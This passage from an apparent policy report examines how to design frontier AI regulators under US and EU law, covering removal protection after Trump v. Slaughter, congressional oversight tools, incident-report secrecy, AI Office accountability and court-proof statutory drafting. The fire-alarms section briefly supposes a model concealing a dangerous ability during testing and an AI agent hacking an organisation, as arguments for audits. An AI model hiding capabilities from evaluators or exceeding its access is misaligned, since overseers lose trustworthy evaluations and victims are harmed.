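| New York | Attorney general for safety duties, the new office for registration | Voters for the attorney general; the governor for the superintendent above the office |
| EU | European Commission | The European Parliament can dismiss all commissioners together; the Commission's president can make one resign |
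| FTC | A majority of commissioners, in some cases through the courts | The president, at will since June 2026 |

### Promotion and safety under one roof

The AI Office also helps European companies develop and adopt AI. Congress once gave the US Atomic Energy Commission a similar pair of jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and eventually broke the commission up.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors. Each new reactor counted as a success in encouraging the industry, so delaying one over safety made that job harder. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. Critics argued that an agency committed to the industry's growth could not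 judge such doubts fairly.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. But the new regulator inherited the old commission's licensing staff. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced some of the new regulator's practices.

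A regulator responsible only for safety can become too cautious, because it takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for useful technology. Congress came to think this had happened with nuclear power, and in 2024 it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. A drafter who accepts a department with that role can at least give the regulator its own budget and no duty to attract investment. It would be a warning sign if the same official announced a company's new data centre and decided whether to investigate the company.

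### Removal protection after *Slaughter*

Until June 2026, Congress could limit the president's control over a commission through removal protection, a rule that lets the president dismiss an agency's leaders only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The legal basis was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without citing any cause listed in the statute. After Humphrey died, his estate won his back pay in court.

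Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court had held that presidents may dismiss executive officers freely. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court avoided applying that ruling by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and therefore not executive. Congress later created many more agencies with the same protection from dismissal.

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

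Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot do the work alone. In his view, officers who use that power are the president's assistants, so the president must be able to remove them. He found support in the first Congress, which concluded after debate in 1789 that the president could dismiss the heads of the new departments.

The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. Roberts classed all of these powers as executive. An AI regulator's powers to make rules, issue orders and impose penalties would count as executive too.

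Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters argued that the Constitution has no provision on removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress has created independent commissions since 1887. They therefore saw no clear rule that could justify overturning so much practice. Sotomayor also named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose independence the ruling threatens, according to FindLaw.

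The majority left open how its ruling applies to specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court, and it acknowledged that some bodies with purely investigative or informative functions may not exercise executive power at all. It also did not directly address officials below the top level. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects arguments that the president can remove them too.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, a 5–4 majority let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled narrowly, on the ground that Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. The majority also said that the governors' removal protection is constitutional, because Congress had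 kept the First and Second Banks of the United States free of presidential control from 1791 onwards.

*Cook* is an interim ruling, and Jones Day notes that both concurring and dissenting justices saw unresolved questions about how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise. The ruling would be of little help to an AI regulator anyway, because the Federal Reserve's exception rests on a history of independent central banking, and AI regulation has no comparable history.

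### Should a president control enforcement?

Roberts defended presidential control mainly on grounds of accountability, arguing that voters know whom to blame for failed enforcement if one elected person is responsible for it. He also doubted that independent agencies are free of politics. He quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in which she observed that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it.

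Humphrey's career supports some of this scepticism. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his *Slaughter* concurrence that Humphrey was a loyal Republican with close connections to northwestern lumber interests, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Removal protection made it harder to dismiss an official with ties to an industry his agency had investigated.

Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about, which weakens the accountability argument. Even if the public learned of a dropped investigation into an AI company, it would rarely decide an election. Frontier developers are also few and rich, and their executives can get a meeting at the White House. Each company may be able to offer a president something, such as a large investment in a contested state.

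In April 1971, President Richard Nixon telephoned the deputy attorney general and ordered him to drop an appeal in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. Nixon backed down two days later after the attorney general warned him that the order would hurt him politically, and the government settled its cases with the company that summer. The public learned of the call only because of the Watergate investigations.

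A president who can dismiss a regulator's head may influence the regulator's decisions without contacting anyone there. Roberts, who wrote both opinions, explained in *Cook* that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would consider that when voting. The head of an AI regulator would have the same worry before opening a case against a company the president admired.

Accountability is therefore a better reason for presidents to set general policy, which voters can see, than to decide individual cases.

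### Does legal independence work?

*Slaughter* matters less if removal protection never had much effect. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi's widely used index of legal independence scores a regulator's statute on matters such as the head's term, the grounds for dismissal, the source of the budget and whether ministers can overturn decisions. Gilardi's 2002 study of 33 European regulators found that governments gave more independence to bodies that regulated economic matters, where credible promises to investors are most valuable. That result doesn't show whether legal independence changes how regulators behave.

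Legal independence can fail in practice, as Gilardi and Martino Maggetti concluded in *The independence of regulatory authorities*. In the 1980s, for example, governors of Argentina's central bank had legal terms of four years but lasted about one year on average, because by custom they resigned when the government or even the finance minister changed.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found a more encouraging result in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They compared regulators' statutes with the turnover of their heads, reasoning that a head who leaves soon after a new government arrives was probably pushed out. Regulators with more independence in law also had more in practice. This is compatible with Gilardi and Maggetti's conclusion, since legal independence can make practical independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

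Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, however, because a head who does whatever each government wants may keep the job for years. Countries that respect their regulators may also be the ones that write protective statutes, in which case the statutes would explain less of the regulators' independence.

Protecting a regulator's head from dismissal can also shift political influence to the appointment, because a government that will find it hard to dismiss someone has more reason to choose an ally. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the regulator had more legal independence.

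On balance, US drafters have lost a useful but unreliable tool. The studies mostly concern European regulators, so they give only a rough idea of how much the loss will matter in the US.

### What a US drafter can still use

A drafter should now assume that the president can dismiss the head of any federal body that makes rules for AI companies or penalizes them. Adding removal protection anyway could backfire, because the U.S. Supreme Court has usually struck out an invalid removal rule and left the rest of the statute standing. The president would then control powers that Congress had meant for an independent agency. Justice Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have delegated so much to the existing commissions if it had foreseen that the president would control them.

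Legislatures can still give a regulator's head a fixed term. A footnote in *Slaughter* describes James Madison's 1789 proposal for a Treasury official who would serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Kemeny's inquiry recommended much the same for nuclear safety, with a single administrator whose term would not coincide with the president's. The president can still fire a head who has a fixed term, but the term makes a small difference because a new president has to fire the head openly rather than accept a routine resignation.

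Senate confirmation is more useful, but mostly before the appointment, when senators can reject a bad candidate or obtain public promises. Afterwards, the president can dismiss the head and leave an acting official in charge for months. The statute should therefore name a career deputy as acting head, although other federal law may let the president choose someone else.

Required qualifications can screen out candidates with no technical background, and conflict-of-interest rules can exclude those with recent financial ties to a developer. Both reduce the risk of capture, but they don't help a qualified, honest official who is afraid of losing the job.

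If Congress chooses a commission, it can require a quorum or a supermajority vote, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If the law also limits how many seats one party can hold, a supermajority rule would require the president's appointees to get a vote from the other side. But a quorum rule could backfire for AI safety, because a president who wanted no enforcement could dismiss enough members to break the quorum and then nominate nobody. The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump fired one member.

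A duty to publish reasons is probably the most useful federal tool, because it binds whoever runs the agency. If a regulator relaxes a rule, a court can check whether its explanation fits the evidence. Courts rarely review a decision not to bring a case, so a drafter should also require a short public statement whenever the agency closes a serious investigation. The statement would give journalists and legislators something to question, though it would not stop a president from interfering.

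A duty to explain a dismissal gives weaker protection. Federal law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Congress could also separate investigation from enforcement. A testing body in the legislative branch could examine models and publish the results, and the president could not dismiss its head, as is already true of Congress's audit office. *Slaughter* seems to leave room for this as long as the body only investigates and informs. It is much less certain that the body could also penalize a developer for refusing access, since that begins to look like enforcing the law. Without that power, it might have to rely on developers to cooperate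 voluntarily or on an executive agency to compel them.

States have the most freedom because *Slaughter* concerns the federal president and does not restrict how states organize their governments. California's privacy regulator has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint the rest. Each of these officials can dismiss their own appointees at any time, but no one else's, so no single politician can replace a majority.

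A state could build an AI regulator the same way, or keep an elected attorney general as a second enforcer, as New York has done. In either case, a developer's allies in Washington could not dismiss the state's enforcers, though they could still persuade Congress to override the state law entirely.

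## Keeping the regulator answerable without directing its cases

Dismissing the head of a regulator is the bluntest way to control it. Legislators can also write the procedures it must follow and review its work afterwards through hearings, audits and budget votes. They can use most of these tools either to hold the regulator to account or to interfere in its cases. At a hearing, a committee member might ask why the regulator's safety standards are so vague, or why it is still investigating a company that employs people in the member's district.

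### Policy and single cases

Vague standards are a matter of general policy, the rules and priorities that apply to every developer. Legislators have good reason to press for changes to general policy. A new rule is public, it affects rival companies alike, and anyone who dislikes it can argue against it. An intervention in a single case usually helps or hurts one company, and others may never hear of it. Once a developer has escaped a penalty this way, other developers have a reason to spend more on lobbyists, and the regulator's staff have a reason to avoid acting against companies with powerful friends.

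Even supporters of strong political control over agencies tend to oppose it in individual cases. Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*, defended President Clinton's practice of directing agencies' regulatory work as part of his own agenda. But she thought presidents should stay out of adjudication, in which an agency decides a dispute involving a particular party.

Legislators who interfere can also ruin a case they want the regulator to win. In 1955, senators questioned the chairman of the FTC about its pending case against the flour company Pillsbury, complaining that the commission had been too soft on mergers. The FTC later ordered Pillsbury to sell the businesses it had bought. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out the order because the senators' questions had deprived Pillsbury of a fair hearing.

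Frontier AI rules cover so few companies that a politician's request to change general policy, such as by raising a compute threshold, may really be a request to exempt one company. A statute can make such exemptions harder to seek by requiring politicians to put any instruction to the regulator in writing and in general terms, and the regulator to publish it.

### Tools set in advance

In 1987, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators steer agencies through the procedures they impose. They proposed that much of administrative law "is written for the purpose of helping elected politicians ...", as quoted in Wikisum's graduate student notes, *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*.

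They start from the premise that legislators cannot easily tell when an agency has drifted from what they intended, and that watching it closely is expensive. If the agency has to announce a draft rule and take comments, the groups it affects can warn legislators before the rule is final. Those groups can also sue if the agency skips a step, so they and the courts do much of the monitoring. Legislators can also make some decisions harder to reach than others by choosing whom the agency must consult and what evidence it must consider. For example, requiring it to estimate each rule's cost to small AI developers would favour leniency, while requiring it to answer every warning from independent testers would favour strictness.

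Political scientists call this last step "deck-stacking", and the evidence for it is mixed. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those Congress meant to benefit, which is the opposite of what deck-stacking should produce.

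Wiseman and Wright (2018) argued that two Supreme Court rulings had also weakened procedure as a means of controlling agencies. *State Farm* (1983) requires agencies to give reasons that fit the evidence, and under *Chevron* (1984) courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so that part of the objection no longer applies.

A drafter can therefore rely on procedure to reveal a regulator's plans early, but not to determine whose comments influence the regulator most. Frontier developers will probably send the longest and best-informed comments. Requiring the regulator to respond in writing to its own scientific advisers would offset some of that advantage.

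Statutory deadlines work best when legislators follow up on them. After faulty Firestone tyres had killed more than a hundred people, Congress gave the US road safety agency until mid-2002 to build a system for collecting manufacturers' data on accident claims. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) recounts that the agency delayed until legislators criticised its head at a hearing that year. It finished the first phase nine months later.

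An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law that may have become outdated, which is attractive for AI, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme of security standards for chemical plants, and federal officials lost the power to enforce them. It is safer to make the regulator's powers permanent and let particular rules expire, such as a list of required tests.

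### Tools used afterwards

Hearings seem to have some effect beyond the tyre case. Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from official watchdogs and newspaper editorials, then checked whether each problem reappeared a year later. Problems that had prompted a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that had not. But committees may choose problems that agencies can easily fix, so the true effect could be smaller.

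The new US Congress is likely to hold hearings on AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that legislators will ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the capacity and independence of the federal AI testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute. These questions are about policy and could strengthen the centre.

Audits cover a regulator's work in more depth than hearings do. An inspector general reviewed the road safety agency's defects office in 2002 and returned in 2004 to check its progress. An auditor who reads only closed files can examine how officials handled a company without influencing an open case.

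Annual reports are common but may achieve little. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016), by Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty, examined competition authorities in 30 countries, using ratings based partly on a survey of the lawyers and economists who deal with them. Authorities with more duties to send politicians plans, budgets and reports did no better work, and in most of the statistical models they did worse. A report that gives specific information, such as how many incidents led to an investigation, might be more useful than a general one.

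Budget votes are more forceful. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed restricting television advertising aimed at children. Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and passed a law removing the main legal ground for the proposal. The funding lapse interrupted all of the agency's work, not just its work on children's advertising.

Congress once had another check, the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an agency's decision without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ended it in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, to remain in the country. In 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled that permission for Chadha and five others from a list of 340 people, without debate or a recorded vote. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure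 through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result, but on the ground that the House had acted like a court deciding individual cases.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 meets the Court's test. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can cancel one through a joint resolution that the president signs or that Congress passes over a veto. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own administration's rules, so the Act matters most after the White House changes party. Congress cancelled one rule under the Act before 2017 and 16 in 2017 and 2018. An AI rule issued late in a president's term would be vulnerable, and the ban on similar rules could leave a gap for years. The Act does not cover orders against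 a single company.

The costs of each tool are roughly as follows.

| Tool | Cost in speed | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Required procedures | Days or weeks per decision | Small if they are the same for every company |
| Consultation rights | Months per rule | Small in law, larger if one side sends most of the comments |
| Deadlines | None, though officials may rush | Small |
| Expiry dates | Little until renewal approaches | Large near renewal, when the regulator needs votes |
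| Hearings | Days of preparation | Small on policy, large on an open case |
| Audits | Weeks of staff time | Small for closed cases |
| Annual reports | Some staff time every year | Small |
| Budget votes | Can stop all work | Large |
| Congressional Review Act | Usually a 60-day wait for major rules | Moderate, because Congress can cancel rules but not decide cases |

### Inspection and complaints

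Legislators have to learn that something is wrong before they can use any of the later tools. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On patrol, legislators look for trouble themselves, such as by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2020). With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then wait for complaints. Other scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that waiting for complaints was a sensible way to spend limited time.

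Legislators do not always act on complaints. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that they respond only when they have an electoral reason to. Few elections are decided by how an AI office handled an incident report.

People also complain selectively. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, compare an agency's clients to students, who complain about an unexpectedly low grade but never about a high one. An AI developer will complain about an order it considers too strict but stay quiet if the regulator wrongly clears its model. A legislature that relied on complaints would hear mostly that its regulator was too harsh.

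The public could balance those complaints if it could see the harm. A patient may notice a bad drug, and an organisation may notice that an AI agent has hacked it. But outsiders cannot tell that a model concealed a dangerous ability during testing, or that the regulator accepted a poor explanation for it. Legislators therefore need some routine inspection of the regulator, such as a yearly check of a random sample of its closed files by an auditor who must understand the technical evidence.

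### Confidential incident reports

Secrecy makes complaints and inspection harder. Under the RAISE Act, New York's AI office must limit access to the risk summaries that developers send it. From January 2028, the office will report on safety incidents to the governor and legislature using only "anonymized and aggregated" information, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. California's annual incident report will be anonymous and aggregated too, and the state exempts the underlying reports from its public-records law.

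There are good reasons to publish only totals, since an attacker could use a detailed report to repeat an incident. But legislators can learn little from totals in an industry with so few companies. If the New York office reported four incidents in a year, legislators could not tell whether one developer was responsible for all of them, or whether the office had done anything in response.

The EU has had similar trouble with its Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first official overview of platform risks as largely a descriptive compilation that is unclear about how it uses its sources.

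A journalist asked the European Commission for the 2023 risk report of the social network X. The Commission refused without checking which parts were sensitive. It later argued that scrutinising a platform's compliance was a private interest. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) rejected that argument and found maladministration. The Commission had already declined to follow the Ombudsman's recommendation, and the findings are not legally binding, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026).

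A legislature can protect secrets and still check its regulator. An auditor or a small committee could read individual incident reports in private. The public could see how many reports arrived, how many led to a demand for documents and how long the regulator took. Committee members who found a problem could not describe it publicly, but they could call the regulator's head to a closed hearing or change the law.

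### Who watches the AI Office

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, so commissioners can direct its cases. Several outside bodies can question its work, but none of them can order it to open or drop an investigation.

The European Parliament can veto changes to the AI Act's thresholds and question commissioners in public. In autumn 2026 Axel Voss, a German member from the Commission president's party, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Act requires an evaluation of the AI Office by August 2028, but the Commission will write it, so Parliament should order its own.

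Member states advise the office through the AI Board, where each has a representative. Ireland chaired the Board's November meeting because it held the EU's rotating presidency. The Board then endorsed rules for electing a chair to a two-year term, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The longer term will give the chair more time to learn what to ask the office.

The scientific panel's independent experts can alert the office to a systemic risk, and Christoph explains that an alert can lead the office to evaluate a model. The experts can warn of harms that ordinary citizens cannot see, but only when they know of the danger themselves.

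The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration, including in the Commission's work on AI. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the code of practice for general-purpose models excused missing energy-use data that the AI Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission said it could only approve or reject the code as a whole, and the Ombudsman asked it to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudsman's proposals aren't binding, but EU institutions accepted 89% of the solutions it proposed during inquiries in 2025. An institution can still refuse in the cases it cares about most, as the Commission did over X.

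### Is independence the opposite of accountability?

Carrigan and Poole (2015) claim that independence brings a regulator stability and expertise but can reduce its public accountability and raise the risk of capture.

Koop and Hanretty distinguish independence from accountability by timing. A regulator is independent if politicians do not interfere in its daily decisions, and accountable if it must explain those decisions to them afterwards. They scored the statutes of the 31 competition authorities on both. If each gain in independence meant an equal loss of accountability, the correlation between the scores would be close to −1. They found −0.16, which was not statistically significant. With so small a sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2, so a moderate trade-off is possible but a one-for-one trade-off is not.

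Spain's authority scored above average on both measures, as did the FTC before the president gained the power to dismiss its members at will. Germany's authority scored below average on both but still earned the top rating by the end of the period, so statutes alone do not determine how well an authority performs.

Requiring a regulator to publish its reasons can make it both more accountable and more independent. Outsiders can check its decisions, and officials can more easily resist a minister's request because they would not want to publish that request as the reason for a decision.

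Unrecorded contact with ministers makes a regulator less independent, because it puts officials under pressure, and less accountable, because neither legislators nor the public can find out who was responsible. The alleged pressure on Britain's National Rivers Authority to go easy on a textile firm had both effects. A statute could require ministers to contact the regulator about an open case only in writing, and require the regulator to publish the correspondence when the case closes.

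### Captured or cautious?

Both a captured regulator and a cautious one may open few cases and impose few fines, so an assessor has to look at how they reach their decisions. One useful sign is whether the regulator seeks evidence. A cautious official may gather it for months before acting, while a captured one would rather not receive evidence that would require action. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. That counts against capture, but how the office uses the answers will be better evidence.

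A regulator that is lenient out of caution should be equally lenient with companies in similar positions. Leniency is more suspicious if the regulator is patient with the largest developers but strict with their smaller rivals, or if it avoids every politically sensitive case. Frequent informal settlements are another warning sign, especially if they leave the meaning of the law unclear. A shortage of staff can produce the same behaviour, but in that case enforcement should increase as the regulator hires.

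Conflicts of interest justify a closer look but do not prove capture. In 2025 two campaign groups complained that consultancies helping the Commission with the AI code of practice had such conflicts, Euronews (2025) reported. An assessor could compare successive drafts of the code to see whether duties became weaker, who asked for the changes and whether the Commission explained them. A regulator can hardly avoid hiring some former employees of AI developers, but it can keep them off cases involving their former employers.

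If the signs conflict, an auditor could remove the companies' names from a set of closed case files and ask outside experts how they would have decided each case. A cautious regulator would probably have been more lenient than the experts towards all companies. If it was more lenient only towards particular companies, caution would be a poor explanation.

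## Drafting powers that courts will uphold

A developer that receives an order can challenge both the order and the statute behind it. Suppose Congress provides that an AI agency "may take measures necessary to prevent catastrophic risk". A developer's lawyers would find this clause easy to attack because it seems to cover every danger and every response. There are six main grounds for a challenge under American law, and a drafter can answer most of them by making the clause more specific.

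### Guidance from Congress

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. But Congress may leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for groups such as rural and low-income customers. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, objected that Congress had set no numerical limit on what the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could collect for the fund.

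Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the scheme. Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and it must give more guidance when an agency's actions affect the whole economy. The FCC could collect only a "sufficient" amount, which the Court read as both a minimum and a maximum, and Congress had specified who should benefit and which services qualified. Kagan did not consider a numeric limit decisive, because a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would have one and still hardly restrain the agency.

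Courts almost never strike down a statute on this ground. The Supreme Court has done so only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review case note *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the justices declined to hear a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's climate powers, avoiding a broader fight over the limits on Congress. But three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* in 2025, and *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that no precedent stops the Court from striking down a law in future.

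Judges would more likely save a vague clause by reading it narrowly. Congress had let the Labor Department set workplace standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety. Under the Court's lead opinion in a 1980 case about benzene, which causes cancer, those words required the department to prove a significant risk first. It had not done so, so it lost its stricter limit on exposure. Judges could likewise decide how probable and how large a catastrophe must be under the AI clause. Congress can avoid this by defining the harm, as the FRONTIER Act does with its thresholds for deaths and damage, and by stating the level of risk the agency must find.

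A related rule limits the power drafters can give to private bodies that test models. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry. Four years later it approved a scheme in which private parties only made recommendations to an agency. In 2025 it upheld the FCC's use of a private fund administrator because the FCC reviews the administrator's figures and makes the final decision. An independent verification organization could therefore test a model and recommend an order, but the agency should decide whether to issue it.

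### Powers that Congress must name

The major questions doctrine is a bigger threat to the clause. Under it, courts doubt that Congress gave an agency a vast and novel power through vague words. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not allow it to push the whole country away from coal.

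A 2021 case about evictions is an even closer parallel. During the pandemic, federal health officials halted many evictions under a law that let them make rules they judged necessary to prevent the spread of disease. The law listed examples, such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court concluded that Congress had meant measures of that kind, so it let evictions resume. An AI agency that relied on "measures necessary" to halt every large training run would be in much the same position.

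The status of the major questions doctrine changed on 20 February 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had relied on a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Chief Justice Roberts noted that no earlier president had used the law to impose tariffs. When Congress granted tariff powers in other laws, it did so explicitly and with limits, such as a 15% cap or a 150-day expiry. But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that used the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

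Ronald Levin, a law professor, concluded in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may now matter less than it had seemed to. Max Sarinsky's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, in Notice & Comment, found that at least five justices would apply it, if at all, only to a power that is unprecedented, transforms the agency's role and has great economic and political significance. Under that test, the doctrine would probably not apply to an order requiring one developer to fix a security fault. A national halt to training would easily meet the third condition, and a court might well find that it met the other two.

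Gorsuch reads the doctrine as requiring an especially clear statement from Congress, while Barrett sees it as common sense about how people read instructions. A statute that expressly lets the agency "suspend the training or use of a model" should satisfy both views. Calling this an emergency power would not help, because Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

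An agency takes the greatest legal risk when it uses an old statute to regulate AI. In 2023 President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies, to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the law authorized this requirement.

### Who interprets the statute

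In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 ruling that overturned *Chevron*, fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for the federal observers on their boats. The Court sided with the companies and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may find the agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to accept it.

An AI agency's authority can depend on how a judge reads a single word. Suppose a statute covers models "trained" with a certain amount of computing power. A developer might train a large model and then use its answers to teach a smaller one. If the agency counted the computing power used in both stages and a judge counted only the second, the smaller model could fall outside the law. Under the vague clause, a judge would also make the final decision on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

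Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the job of defining a statutory term. A court then checks that the agency stayed within the grant and reasoned properly. The FRONTIER Act does this by directing the Under Secretary to write rules on which changes to a model trigger new duties. Judges also still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, so Congress can turn some arguments about meaning into arguments about evidence. For example, a statute that covers "a model that the agency finds, after testing, can do X" gives the agency more room than one that covers "a dangerous model".

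A court's independent interpretation of a statute can even keep it from being struck down. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the FCC's powers narrowly. That reading helped the law survive the nondelegation challenge but left the FCC with less power than its critics had feared.

### Juries and fines

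The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in federal lawsuits of the kind that common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had used its own proceedings to fine the manager of two investment funds for fraud. The majority held that civil penalties are meant to punish, and that punishment was traditionally a matter for courts with juries. If the AI agency treated fines as "measures necessary" and imposed them itself, a developer would cite *Jarkesy* to demand a jury trial.

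Congress now has a working model in the FCC's procedure for assessing penalties, which eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld on 4 June 2026 in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* The FCC had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure because the FCC's orders do not oblige anyone to pay. If a company ignores an order, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it must prove the case to a jury as if the FCC had found no facts. Meanwhile, no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid order against the company.

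The weakness is that the Justice Department may never sue. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could let an agency bring its own cases in court. It also describes bills that would let companies choose between the agency's proceedings and a federal court, since a company that chooses the agency voluntarily waives its right to a jury. For frontier AI, the power to sue is more useful than offering this choice, because developers can afford a trial and most would probably choose federal court, the slower route.

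A pending case could tighten the rules further. The Labor Department had imposed hundreds of thousands of dollars in penalties and back wages on Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, over its treatment of foreign workers. In an opinion by Hardiman (2025), an appeals court held that the farm was entitled to have the case heard in federal court. The government responds in the Department of Labor's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026) that the case concerns "public rights", a category that includes immigration and that officials have long decided without courts. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 November and seemed divided, according to *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026).

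AI safety is not among the historic categories of public rights, so a drafter should not count on courts allowing fines without a jury. A 1977 precedent did allow them for workplace-safety violations, because the duties had no equivalent in common law. The same reasoning might cover a developer's failure to file a report, but lying in a report looks a lot like common-law fraud.

Corrective orders are easier than fines to defend without a jury, because courts of equity, which sat without juries, traditionally issued such orders. The statute should therefore separate the power to order a fix from the power to fine. State legislatures have more freedom, since the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states. New York's AI office does not have to offer a federal jury when it fines a developer for failing to register, though state constitutions have jury rights of their own.

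### Compelled disclosure

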